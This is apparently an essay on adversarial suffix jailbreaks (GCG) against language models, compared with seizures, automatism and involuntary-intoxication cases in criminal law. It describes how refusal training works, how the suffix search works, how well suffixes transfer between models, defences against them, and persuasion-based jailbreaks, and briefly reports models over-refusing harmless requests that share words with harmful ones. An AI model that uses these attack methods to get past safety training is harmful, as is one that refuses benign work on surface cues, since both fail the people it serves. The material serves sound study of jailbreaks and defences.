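# Adversarial suffix attacks on language models: is the harmful output more like a seizure or a choice?

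## What refusal is, and what an adversarial suffix does to it

An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens (the words, word fragments and punctuation marks that a language model takes as input) that an attacker adds to the end of a harmful request so that the model answers it instead of refusing. A search program finds the string, which usually looks like gibberish to a human reader. For example, a chat model that declines to explain how to break into a house may explain it once the suffix is added. Researchers have studied the effect since 2023, both by counting replies and by measuring what the network computes internally. Their results bear on whether to describe the harmful output as something the model did or something that happened to it.

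### How a chat model produces a reply

Given a sequence of tokens, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one of the likely tokens, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, so a reply of three hundred tokens takes three hundred runs. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) expresses the probability of a whole text as the product of each token's probability given all the tokens before it. Each token of the reply becomes input for the next, so the opening words affect everything after them.

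The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96). The list at one token and one layer is called an activation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the activations at a token as a running sum, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the current sum and adds the result to it. That result stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. The sum can hold a few hundred numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. After the last layer, the model converts the sum at the final token into a score for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

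A layer has two parts. The feed-forward part processes each token separately, and the attention part moves information between tokens. The attention part has several heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes weights over that token and the ones before it, then copies in a mixture of their contents according to those weights. The weights add up to one, so a head that gives more weight to one stretch of the prompt gives less to the rest. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) builds on the fact that attention is the only route by which one token can affect the activations at another. A nonsense string at the end of a message can therefore change the reply only through attention, where researchers can trace or block its influence.

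Chat models also usually rely on a chat template to separate the user's words from the model's. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how the template wraps every message in special tokens that mark the speaker's role, then ends with an assistant marker that cues the model to begin its reply. The text in an attack therefore follows a fixed order: the harmful request, the suffix, the chat-template tokens, and the model's output.

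Those closing template tokens are the same for every request and have no content of their own, but the model computes the first word of its reply at the last of them, using information that attention has gathered there. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) therefore concentrated their measurements on these tokens in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that when researchers inserted the assistant marker again partway through a harmful reply, the activations at the marker separated harmful from harmless text far more clearly than the activations at the reply's own words did.

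### How training teaches refusal

A base model, which has had only a first round of training on a very large body of text, will continue almost any text it is given. Developers usually train it further in two ways to make it refuse. In supervised fine-tuning, they supply example replies, including refusals of harmful requests, and adjust the model's weights to make those replies more probable. In preference training, human raters or another model compare the model's candidate replies, and the weights are adjusted to favour the better ones. Both methods change the probabilities of replies without giving the model a written rule to consult. The result, called refusal, is that the most probable reply to a harmful request is one that declines it.

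Many models refuse in much the same words each time. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that 96.1% of the replies that Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, gave to 330 harmful requests began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of the model, which had received no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", that share fell to 2.1%. People who write those words rarely go on to do what was asked, and the base model had learned that pattern from ordinary text. Safety training could therefore achieve most of its visible effect by making a few opening words more likely.

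Qi and colleagues have good evidence that this is roughly what happened. They took harmful requests paired with harmful answers and compared the next-token probabilities of a safety-trained model and its base model at each position in the answer. The two differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that. When they supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer themselves, the trained models went on to produce harmful content more than half the time, up from almost never. The training data explain much of this. People who write example refusals do not start by complying and then break off, and a model that already opens with a refusal hardly ever produces the bad openings that preference training could penalise.

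Shallow refusal is common, but how far refusal extends into a reply depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged training method with a standard form of preference training on three models. The staged method suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply.

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, argue that stock refusals are also poorly connected to what the user asked. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, half of the replies to harmful requests opened with the same four words, whereas the most common opening among replies to ordinary requests accounted for about 1%. The team then trained a model on harmful requests paired with a fixed refusal, a fixed and irrelevant sentence, or a safe answer written for each request. The model learned the refusal and the irrelevant sentence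 at about the same speed. Within about 100 training steps it reproduced them almost perfectly, even in reply to harmful requests it had not seen. It never came close to reproducing the individually written answers, partly because one constant string is easier to match word for word than a thousand different answers. The strength of the training signal on the model's output weights is better evidence for their argument. It was similar for the fixed refusal (58.6) and an arbitrary fixed string (54.4), and much lower for the individually written answers (7.3). Zhang and colleagues concede that these figures cannot separate the effect of a reply's length from the effect of its fit to the request.

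*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports a compatible result on over-cautious refusals. A model should decline "How do I shoot someone?" and answer "Where can I shoot a good photo?", but many models refuse both. Training on refusal statements made models rely on surface cues such as the word "shoot". Training only on the reasons for refusing, without the refusal statement, reduced these mistakes at a comparable level of safety.

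This evidence comes mostly from small open models and may not apply to every model on the market. It still affects the comparison with a seizure, which interrupts a person's control over their body. If a model's refusal is little more than a trained opening phrase triggered by certain cues, a suffix that removes it may not have interrupted anything that counts as control.

Companies also add other safeguards around their models, and these are easy to confuse with refusal. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which separate classifiers, some using the model's activations, screen each exchange and can stop it. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested monitors on 647 harmful requests, each worded at three levels of bluntness, and found that the monitors mostly missed the requests the model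 would answer. A product can block an attack even when the model inside it has failed to refuse, so a failed attack on a product is weak evidence about the model's own refusal.

### The search for a suffix

People wrote the first well-known jailbreaks by hand, crafting prompts that got a model past its refusal training. Automated attacks had a longer history in image recognition, where tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it. Text was harder to attack this way because a program can change a pixel slightly but can only swap one token for another. Early automated searches for jailbreaks mostly failed.

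Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, changed that with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. The method leaves the harmful request as it is and varies only the string after it. To compare one string with another it needs a number to minimise, and Zou and colleagues chose

loss = −log p(target | prompt)

where the prompt is the request plus the suffix inside its chat template, and the target is an agreeable opening to the reply, such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. If the model gives that opening a probability of one in a thousand, the loss is about 6.9 (with natural logarithms). At one in two it is about 0.7. The target stops at the opening, and the harmful content itself never enters the formula. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a model which has begun by agreeing will probably carry on,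 and the later findings of Qi and colleagues explain why that bet paid off. The restatement keeps the request in play: a suffix that merely changed the subject and asked for a joke could also produce a "Sure".

Everything in the network after the choice of tokens is smooth arithmetic, so the search program can compute a gradient, which estimates how the loss would change if a different token stood at a given place in the suffix. The estimate is rough because a gradient describes the effect of small steps, and swapping a token is a jump. The program therefore uses the gradient to suggest swaps, runs the model on a number of them, keeps the one that lowers the loss most, and repeats the process. Two earlier methods, HotFlip and AutoPrompt, used gradients over tokens in nearly the same way.

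The procedure scores a suffix only by how probable it makes the agreeable opening, not by its grammar, relevance to the request or readability. An excellent argument for complying and a string of punctuation and broken words would score equally well if they made that opening equally probable. Readable strings are a tiny fraction of all possible strings, so a search with no preference for them mostly finds unreadable ones.

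Zou and colleagues noticed that one of their strings contained a readable phrase that roughly stated the search's goal, an instruction to restate the request with an agreeable word in front. They had the impression that such fragments appeared more often when the search worked on several requests and models at once. They had not set up the search to produce readable text, and other strings showed much less structure. The observation is anecdotal, but it shows that we can't conclude a string is meaningless to the model just because a blind search produced it. A string that people can't read can still shift the model's activations in the way a meaningful phrase would.

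On Llama-2-7B-Chat, a single suffix that the search had fitted to one set of requests succeeded on 84 of 100 others. This ability to work across many requests is called universality. Strings from open models also worked on closed ones that the team could reach only through their public interfaces. The attack success rate, which counted a request as answered if any of several strings succeeded, was above 80% on GPT-3.5, 66% on PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude 2. Zou and colleagues suspected that a separate content filter in front of Claude partly explained its low figure. These results are now dated. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, found that smaller models were still vulnerable, while larger ones resisted at the study's limited computing budget. GCG is still a standard tool for automated testing, and much of what researchers know about how suffixes work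 comes from models small enough to analyze internally.

### Jailbreaks that work through what they say

The natural comparison is with a semantic jailbreak, a fluent prompt that gets past refusal through its content, by casting the model as a character without scruples, inventing a professional context, or arguing that it should comply. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) require such a prompt to read as ordinary language, which they check by its perplexity (how poorly a language model predicts the text). They also require that it contain no short piece whose removal would stop it from working.

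The condition about removal is the main thing that separates adversarial suffixes from semantic jailbreaks such as role-play. Deleting a suffix leaves the bare harmful request, which the model refuses. A well-made role-play usually survives the loss of a sentence, because the pretence runs through the whole text. A semantic jailbreak gives the model something that would be a reason to comply if it were true or if the fiction were innocent. Some of these prompts could deceive a person, and we can explain how. We can't give that kind of explanation for a typical suffix.

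Pratap and colleagues group GCG with PAIR, an attack in which one language model generates prompts to persuade another to comply, because both are automated. But PAIR's prompts are fluent and persuasive, so by the definition above they belong with the semantic jailbreaks. The two families differ in whether the prompt works through its meaning, regardless of whether a person or a machine wrote it.

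### How researchers study the effect

In behavioural tests, researchers send a model harmful requests with and without an attack and score the replies, without examining what happens inside the model. Arditi and colleagues used two scores, one that looks for stock phrases of refusal and one from a separate model that judges whether the reply is harmful, because a reply can avoid every stock phrase and still be nonsense. Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model made any reasonable attempt at the task. Because papers score replies differently, their success rates are only loosely comparable, and researchers can't tell from a success rate how the model produced its replies.

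Reading activations means recording the numbers inside the network while it processes a prompt. A common method takes the average activations over many harmful requests and subtracts the average over many harmless ones. The difference is a direction in the space of activations, and researchers can measure how far any new prompt lies along it. Another method trains a probe, a simple formula that uses the activations to predict something about the prompt, such as whether the request is harmful. Both methods show what information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it.

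Researchers test what the model uses by changing its activations and observing the reply. Arditi and colleagues did this with the refusal direction, a single direction tied to whether a model declines. Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked attention from the suffix to particular later tokens, and in other runs copied attention outputs from a successful attack into a failed one. A pathway was necessary for the attack if blocking it restores refusal, and its contents were sufficient if copying them makes a failed attack succeed. Interventions give the strongest evidence about causes, but a heavy-handed edit can put the network into a state that no real prompt would produce, and its behaviour in that state may not be a good guide to its behaviour on real prompts.

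### The question

When a meaningless string switches off refusal, did the model choose to comply?

The question makes more sense given how developers describe their models. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it hopes its model will "have good values", as a person can while being very good at a job. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by thezvi, quotes a passage in which Anthropic wants the model to act as a "transparent conscientious objector" when it declines a task. An objector has reasons for refusing, and someone who changes the objector's mind does so by giving other reasons, good or bad. An adversarial suffix doesn't appear to give the model reasons at all. This invites comparison with a person whose arm strikes someone during an epileptic seizure, whom criminal law treats differently from a person who decides to strike.

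The seizure comparison is awkward because a convulsion produces movement without purpose, whereas a model under a suffix attack can write an organised, relevant answer to the request it would have refused. Whatever the suffix disrupts, the model can still largely understand and carry out the request. The answer therefore depends on what happens inside the network, specifically whether the model still represents the request as harmful, and whether the suffix acts on refusal through something like content or by crowding out the request.

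## Seizures, automatism and drugged defendants in medicine and law

A convulsion has no purpose, but some people walk about, speak or handle objects during a seizure. Courts have had to decide whether a person in that state acted or whether something happened to them. They have also had to judge a defendant who said that someone had secretly drugged him, but who seemed to know what he was doing.

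### What people do during a seizure

A seizure is a brief episode in which groups of nerve cells in the brain fire excessively or in abnormal synchrony. Its visible signs depend largely on where the activity starts and how far it spreads. In a tonic-clonic seizure, the kind most people picture, the activity involves both sides of the brain. The person loses consciousness, stiffens and then jerks rhythmically, usually for a minute or two, and remembers nothing of it afterwards.

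A focal seizure begins on one side of the brain and may stay there. If it stays in the area that controls an arm, the arm can jerk while the person is fully aware but unable to stop it. Other focal seizures impair awareness. The person may stare and not answer when spoken to, and may smack their lips, fumble with buttons or wander round the room. Neurologists call these movements automatisms, and judges in older cases called seizures of this kind psychomotor epilepsy. The legal term automatism is broader and covers any bodily movement outside the person's control, including a convulsion.

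Most medical automatisms are simple and repetitive, but a few are complex. In 1888 the neurologist John Hughlings Jackson published an extreme example, the account of a doctor with epilepsy he called Dr Z. Dr Z was about to examine a young patient's chest when he felt a seizure coming on. The next thing he remembered was sitting at a writing table, talking to someone else, with the patient gone. An hour later he found the patient in bed, along with a note in his own handwriting that diagnosed pneumonia at the base of the left lung. He examined the patient again and reached the same diagnosis. He had apparently examined the patient, made a correct diagnosis and given sensible advice during the gap in his memory. Dr Z wondered whether the first diagnosis was unconscious or only unremembered, and nobody can settle that from his report.

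Most seizures have no obvious outside trigger. In reflex epilepsy a specific stimulus sets them off, most often flickering light. On 16 December 1997 Japanese television showed an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* in which the screen flashed red and blue about twelve times a second for several seconds. About 685 of the millions who watched went to hospital, most of them children. Some complained only of headache or nausea, but many of those who had a seizure had no history of epilepsy.

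The animators used the flashes to show an explosion, but what they depicted made no difference. Hospitals test for the same sensitivity with a plain flashing lamp. The rate, brightness and colour of the flashes affect a susceptible brain whether or not the viewer understands anything.

### The voluntary act

A court usually needs to establish that a defendant acted before it asks what they intended. The *Model Penal Code*, the American Law Institute's 1962 template for US state criminal codes, requires "conduct which includes a voluntary act" for guilt. It excludes reflexes, convulsions, movements during unconsciousness or sleep, conduct during hypnosis or resulting from hypnotic suggestion, and any other movement that is not a product of the person's "effort or determination".

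Hypnosis differs from the other items on the list because the subject has to understand a verbal suggestion to carry it out, perhaps in several steps. The drafters knew of the common view that people under hypnosis will not follow suggestions they find repugnant. They still listed hypnosis with convulsions because they thought the subject too dependent on the hypnotist for the conduct to count as voluntary.

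Discussions of automatism in English law usually start with the House of Lords' decision in *Bratty v Attorney-General for Northern Ireland* (1961). George Bratty gave a woman a lift and strangled her with a stocking. He told the police that a terrible feeling and then "a sort of a blackness" had come over him, but he also described, in order, how he had seized her, tightened the stocking and left her by the road. His lawyers suggested psychomotor epilepsy. One defence doctor called it practically the only possibility he could think of, while the prosecution's specialist thought it extremely unlikely but could not rule it out. The trial judge let the jury consider insanity, which it rejected, but not automatism as a separate defence. The Lords upheld the murder conviction.

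One of the judges, Lord Denning, defined an involuntary act as either a movement that the muscles make "without any control by the mind", such as a spasm, reflex or convulsion, or anything a person does while unaware of doing it, as in concussion or sleepwalking. Only one of these conditions has to be met, so the definition covers a man who is conscious but can't control the jerking of his arm, as well as a sleepwalker, whose movements can be well coordinated.

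Denning then narrowed the category. A defendant who was conscious at the time has no defence merely because he has forgotten what he did. If he knew what he was doing, his act is not involuntary just because he could not resist the impulse, though in some places that may support a partial defence to murder. Failing to foresee the consequences doesn't make an act involuntary either.

Courts presume that people have the mental capacity to act voluntarily, so a defendant who claims a blackout needs supporting evidence, normally medical. Denning quoted another judge's remark that a blackout is "one of the first refuges of a guilty conscience". Once the defence has produced enough evidence to raise the issue, though, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the act was voluntary.

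The Law Commission's *Insanity and Automatism* (2012), a review by the body that advises on law reform in England and Wales, collects four judicial definitions of automatism. All four define it by a lack of awareness or control. The Commission also quotes the legal scholar Andrew Ashworth, who describes the plea as a "denial of authorship", a claim that the event was "something which happened to D", the defendant.

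The Commission reads recent cases as requiring a total loss of control. The Court of Appeal applied that requirement to a lorry driver who had crashed on a motorway. His expert said the monotony of the road had put him into a state of "driving without awareness", in which he could still make small steering corrections. The court held that this could not be automatism, because he had kept some control.

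That ruling is hard to reconcile with what courts have accepted about sleepwalkers. In *R. v. Parks* (1992), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal of Kenneth Parks, who had driven 23 kilometres to his parents-in-law's home during the night, killed his mother-in-law with a kitchen knife and seriously injured his father-in-law. He then drove to a police station and told the officers what he had done. Five doctors testified for the defence that he had been sleepwalking, that a sleepwalker cannot carry out a plan made while awake, and that Parks could not have intended, understood or stopped the attack. One of them, Frank Ervin, said that in deep sleep the cortex, the part of the brain that controls thought and voluntary movement, is "effectively in coma". Deeper, older structures remain active, and they can move a person around and respond to stimuli more or less by reflex.

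A drive of that length demands constant adjustment to the road, far more than the lorry driver's small corrections. The doctors' explanation also went unchallenged, because the prosecution had its own experts in court but called none of them. Some sleep specialists have since doubted that Parks was asleep. The judgment is good authority on how the law treats organised conduct without awareness, but it is weaker evidence that conduct this organised can happen without awareness.

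### Why a seizure can lead to an insanity verdict

An English defendant can show that he was having a seizure and still be convicted. Patrick Sullivan kicked a man in the head and body during an attack of psychomotor epilepsy. According to Oxford University Press's *Chapter 14 Interactive key cases*, nobody challenged his evidence that he remembered nothing of it. The trial judge ruled that the only defence open to him was insanity, which then meant compulsory detention in hospital. Sullivan instead pleaded guilty to assault occasioning actual bodily harm, as LawTeacher's *R v Sullivan* (2021) records. The House of Lords upheld the conviction in 1983 but accepted that it was regrettable to label epilepsy as insanity.

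The reasoning goes back to *Bratty*, where Denning treated any mental disorder that "has manifested itself in violence and is prone to recur" as a disease of the mind. He accepted that an act during such an episode was involuntary, but he worried that an outright acquittal would leave the person free to do it again.

Later courts turned this concern into a distinction between internal and external causes, with strange results that the Law Commission describes. A diabetic who loses control because insulin has lowered his blood sugar too far has an external cause and may go free. If he loses control because he didn't take his insulin, the cause is internal and the defence is insanity. English judges have also classed sleepwalking as an internal cause. A man named Burgess, who hit a sleeping friend with a video recorder, received an insanity verdict on facts similar to those in *Parks*, although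 the medical evidence differed. Burgess's own expert called his condition pathological and thought it could recur, while the doctors in *Parks* said sleepwalking was not an illness and put the risk of another attack close to zero.

Courts elsewhere have acquitted people with epilepsy outright. In *R v Mkize* (1959), a South African court acquitted a man who had stabbed his sister to death during what it called an "epileptic equivalent", finding that he had acted without will, purpose or reasoning. Commentary that the Hawaii State Legislature publishes with its penal code describes similar US cases involving epilepsy, head injury and sleepwalking, in which courts accepted "unconscious, but highly animated, action" as an absolute defence.

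The Law Commission's *The defence of insanity*, which describes a reform project planned but not yet begun, calls the label "insane" simply wrong for people with epilepsy. Until the law changes, an English insanity verdict after a seizure mostly reflects a policy about future danger, so it is poor evidence that the court thought the person had acted.

### Fault before the seizure

Courts expect people who know they have seizures to take precautions. In *R v Schoonwinkel*, a South African case of 1953, a driver had a seizure, hit another car and killed a passenger in it. He had had only two earlier attacks, both minor, the last long before the crash. The court acquitted him because it found that his mind had been a blank and that he would not normally have realised the danger of driving. It distinguished the earlier case of *R v Victor*, in which a court had convicted a driver who had a long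 history of fits and no good reason to think he would not have another.

New York's highest court reached a similar position in *People v. Decina* (1956). Emil Decina knew he was liable to seizures but drove alone, had a seizure at the wheel and killed four children. The court held that the charge was legally valid because he had chosen to drive with that knowledge. A lower appeal court had overturned his conviction and ordered a new trial because the jury had heard confidential medical evidence from a doctor, and the highest court left that order in place.

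None of these decisions treats the seizure itself as an act. Neither Decina nor Schoonwinkel could control his car during his seizure, but the cases differed in what each man knew when he started the engine. The *Model Penal Code* allows for this because it requires only that the conduct include a voluntary act, such as setting off in the car. The High Court of Australia reasoned similarly about Ryan, a robber who shot a man when a sudden movement made his finger jerk on the trigger. Its chief justice accepted that the shot itself could be involuntary, but Ryan had deliberately pointed a loaded and cocked gun with the safety catch off, and his murder conviction stood.

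In English law, someone who drinks, takes dangerous drugs or skips meals after taking insulin may lose the defence of automatism if they knew they risked losing control. According to the Law Commission, the outcome depends partly on the offence. If the crime requires a specific intention, self-inflicted automatism can still lead to an acquittal, because the person never formed that intention. A lesser charge that requires only recklessness may succeed.

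### The drugged defendant

In *R v Kingston*, an English jury convicted Barry Kingston in 1992 of indecently assaulting a 15-year-old boy. Kingston's co-defendant, Penn, had drugged the boy and recorded the assault to blackmail Kingston. Kingston argued that Penn had secretly drugged him too, that he would not otherwise have assaulted the boy, and that he had no memory of it. The judge told the jury to acquit if the drug meant that Kingston had not intended the assault or might not have intended it. If they were sure that he had intended it, the drug made no difference, because "a drugged intent is still an intent". The jury's verdict was ten to two, and Kingston received a five-year sentence.

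The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 1993. It reasoned that if someone else's secret act had caused Kingston to lose his self-control and form an intention he would not otherwise have formed, the fault that mattered was not his. In 1994 the House of Lords unanimously disagreed. Tan (1994), in *Law Report*, summarises Lord Mustill's reasons. Kingston claimed that the drug had lowered his resistance to a desire he normally controlled, not that it had created the desire. Mustill saw the attraction of not punishing a man for the result of something outside his will, but held that the mental element of a crime is about what the defendant intended, whether or not he was morally to blame for intending it.

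Mustill also thought a new defence would clash with the rule that an overwhelming impulse arising entirely within a person is no defence, even though that person may be no more to blame for the impulse than Kingston was for the drug. Juries would also need evidence about the defendant's personality and the disinhibiting effects of many drugs, and false claims would be easy to make. A judge could take the circumstances into account when sentencing.

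The case then went back to the Court of Appeal, which let the conviction stand in March 1995. Kingston complained to the European Commission of Human Rights that the courts had removed a defence that existed when he committed the offence. In *Kingston v. the United Kingdom* (1997), the Commission declared the complaint inadmissible because no English authority had ever established such a defence. Crown Prosecution Service guidance still follows the Lords' ruling.

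The ruling does not depend on Kingston's story being true, since the judge's direction allowed the jury to convict without deciding whether anyone had drugged him. Australia's federal criminal code, by contrast, excuses conduct that results from intoxication the person did not bring about. *8.5 Involuntary intoxication*, a guide to the code from the Attorney-General's Department, traces the rule partly to the Court of Appeal's decision in this case. The disagreement is about blame, however. The Court of Appeal and the Lords both accepted that Kingston could have acted intentionally under the drug, and neither treated his conduct as like a convulsion.

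### The person who sends the stimulus

When someone deliberately triggers another person's seizure, attention moves to the person who triggered it. In December 2016 the American journalist Kurt Eichenwald, who had written publicly about his epilepsy, opened a Twitter message containing a strobing image and the words "You deserve a seizure for your posts". He had a seizure. Texas prosecutors charged a Maryland man with aggravated assault and treated the image as a deadly weapon. Eichenwald also sued, and in 2018 a federal judge in Maryland allowed his claim for battery to go ahead, without deciding whether it should succeed. Battery is a civil wrong that normally involves physical contact, but the judge did not accept that the unusual means of causing the harm ruled out the claim.

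The UK has since made it a specific offence to send flashing images electronically with the intention of harming someone with epilepsy. The offence, in section 183 of the Online Safety Act 2023, applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. The sender must know or suspect that a particular person with epilepsy might see the images, or be able to foresee that someone with the condition would. Harm includes seizures, alarm and distress, and the maximum sentence is five years in prison.

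Eichenwald's lawsuit treated the strobing image as a kind of touching. The image was not an attempt to persuade him of anything, whatever the message said in words. Penn's alleged drugging of Kingston also worked without persuasion, but it led to an intentional act by Kingston, so the courts had two people to hold responsible.

### Four marks of a seizure

Four features recur in these cases: any trigger works without giving the person a reason, their awareness is impaired, their conduct does not respond to reasons during the episode, and afterwards they do not regard what happened as their own doing. A tonic-clonic seizure set off by flickering light has all four, but most of the other episodes match this description less closely.

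| Episode | Trigger gives no reason | Awareness impaired | No response to reasons | Disowned afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tonic-clonic seizure from flicker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jerking arm in an aware focal seizure | Usually no trigger | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dr Z's diagnosis | No known trigger | Unclear | Only in part | He did not remember it |
| Parks, on his doctors' account | No known trigger | Yes | Yes, though he steered a car | He blamed himself, then denied having acted |
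| Kingston, on his own account | Yes, a drug | Unclear | No, if he acted on an intention | Yes |

Disowning the conduct is the weakest evidence of the four. Kingston disowned the assault and said he had forgotten it, but his conviction still stood. Parks told the police "It's all my fault" immediately after the killing, which fits a horrified man who has just woken up as well as a guilty one. People also have a motive to disown a crime, so judges ask for medical evidence.

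Impaired awareness is common but not essential, because a person can be awake while their arm jerks. The nature of the trigger does not determine whether an act is voluntary either. Neither a flickering light nor a drug gives a person a reason to act, but the light can cause a convulsion, while Kingston's drug, if there was one, released a desire that he then acted on. A hypnotic suggestion does have a meaning, yet the *Model Penal Code* does not classify the resulting conduct as voluntary.

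The remaining test, whether the person can respond to reasons, separates the cases best. Someone having a convulsion can't stop because they are given a reason to. Kingston's lawyers, by contrast, had to say that he could still form an intention and had only become worse at resisting it. The distinction is less clear in complex automatisms. A sleepwalker who steers round a bend is responding to the road, but that doesn't mean he would respond to a plea to stop. Parks's doctors said that he could not have stopped. Dr Z is harder to explain this way, because the sounds in a patient's chest are reasons for a diagnosis, and he seems to have weighed them correctly. If he really was unaware at the time, then a person can reason competently about a task during a seizure while being unable to consider whether to be doing it at all.

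## Behavioural tests: how suffixes and persuasion differ from outside

Researchers can test whether a language model responds to reasons by sending it the same request thousands of times and changing one thing in the prompt each time. A court usually has to judge from a single, unrepeatable episode whether a defendant could respond to reasons. If a jailbreak works through its meaning, rewording it should preserve most of its effect, and changing its claims should change the effect. If it works through its exact tokens, a few typos may break it.

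### How improbable the strings are

Adversarial suffixes look strange, and perplexity puts a number on the strangeness. It measures how badly a language model predicts a text of n tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens))

The sum runs over every token in the text. A perplexity of 10 means the model predicted the text about as well as if it had been guessing among ten equally likely tokens at each step. Pratap and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which nearly 90% of GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000.

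*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested a filter that rejects any prompt above a perplexity threshold. The filter caught every prompt that the search had produced and let through all the plain harmful requests in the test set. It is designed to detect odd text, and most harmful requests are well written, so letting them through was not a failure. Pratap and colleagues tried a perplexity filter on 100 semantic jailbreaks, which had no odd text for it to detect. It flagged none of the 3,000 trials across six open models, although 346 ended in a successful jailbreak.

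A high perplexity score doesn't prove that a text is meaningless. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that code, web addresses and mathematics can also score high, and all of these mean something to a reader who knows the notation. A high score shows that a suffix is unlike the text a model usually processes. To find out whether the suffix works through its meaning, researchers have to test altered versions of it.

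### What a few changed characters do

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, took GCG suffixes that worked on two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, and randomly changed between 5% and 20% of their characters. They inserted extra characters, replaced scattered ones, or overwrote a continuous block. At nearly every level the attack's success rate at least halved, and at 10% it fell below 1% for some kinds of edit. (The paper is inconsistent about which kinds, giving insertions and blocks in the text but scattered replacements in a figure caption.) The team used this weakness to build a defence that runs the model on several randomly altered copies of each prompt and follows the majority.

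Their mathematical guarantee for the defence assumed a cliff edge. A suffix would keep working until some fixed number of characters had changed, and beyond that number it would always fail. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, checked this assumption and found a slope instead. For scattered replacements on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

success rate ≈ 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

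where k is the number of changed characters. The curve starts at about 30%, drops to 15% after two changes and is just above 4% after six. It then levels off at 1.3% and never reaches zero. Prompts from PAIR, the attack in which one model writes persuasive prompts for another, needed more changes for the same fall.

One token often covers several characters, so changing ten scattered characters in a hundred can replace a large share of the tokens. Misspellings have the same effect on an English sentence, but the sentence, unlike a suffix, has intended words, and a model can usually recover them because its training text is full of misspellings.

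A reader can follow an argument despite spelling errors, so a suffix's sensitivity to spelling is strong evidence against the idea that it works like an argument. In this respect, a suffix resembles the flashes in the *Pokémon* episode.

This fragility is weaker evidence that the string carries no content at all. A line of computer code has a meaning, and it also fails when one character is wrong. Some of the fragility also comes from the search, which picked each token because it lowered the loss in combination with the others, so a random change will probably raise the loss.

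### Moving a suffix to another model

People who share a language can usually follow the same argument. Similarly, if suffixes worked through a meaning that all models shared, a suffix that succeeded on one model should tend to succeed on others. Early results fit this prediction. Zou and colleagues reported that suffixes they had found on open models got GPT-4 to give harmful answers to 53.6% of requests.

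Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested this more widely, on 13 open models. They repeated the search with the same groups of source models Zou and colleagues used, found three suffixes for each group, and measured how much each suffix raised the share of harmful replies from other models. The average increase was zero on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and one version of Starling-7B. Suffixes didn't even transfer reliably between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. They reproduced the earlier transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

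Training made a large difference. The three families that resisted had all gone through preference training for safety, and they were hard to break even when the search ran on them directly. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, three suffixes made for that model raised the share of harmful replies by an average of only 4 percentage points. Models that had learned to refuse from example replies alone were much easier to break, and a suffix that worked on them often worked on new kinds of request. Suffixes vary widely in how well they carry over to new requests, which Ben-Tov and colleagues link to how strongly they capture the model's attention. Results also varied widely between runs of the same search, so one impressive suffix may be weak evidence of how well the method works.

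More recent results show the same pattern. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested suffixes made for a small Qwen model on seven other models. About 25% to 36% still worked within the Qwen family. The success rate was below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but reached 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash with suffixes meant to work on many tasks. These suffixes were used for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads while doing a task for someone else. A model can follow planted instructions without any failure of refusal, so the results apply only indirectly to harmful requests.

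Related models share much of their training data and often their token vocabulary, which would explain why a suffix transfers between models in a family but rarely to models outside it. Its effect seems to depend on details particular to that family, much as a flickering light can trigger a seizure in one viewer and leave most others unaffected.

### Forty ways to persuade a model

Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, tried to persuade models to comply with harmful requests. They listed 40 persuasion techniques from social science, including logical appeals, endorsements by authorities and threats, and trained a version of GPT-3.5 to rewrite such requests using each technique. In their first experiment, they generated 20 rewrites for every pairing of a technique with one of 42 requests from 14 categories of harm, for a total of 33,600 prompts.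 They sent these to GPT-3.5 and had GPT-4 grade the replies for harmfulness from 1 to 5, counting only a 5 as a success.

GPT-3.5 refused the plain requests but answered some of the persuasive versions in every category. Logical appeals and endorsements by authorities worked best, with success rates above 60% in some categories, while threats were generally less effective. The best technique depended on the subject. Logical appeals worked well for requests about practising law without a licence but poorly for political campaigning, where appeals to negative emotions did better.

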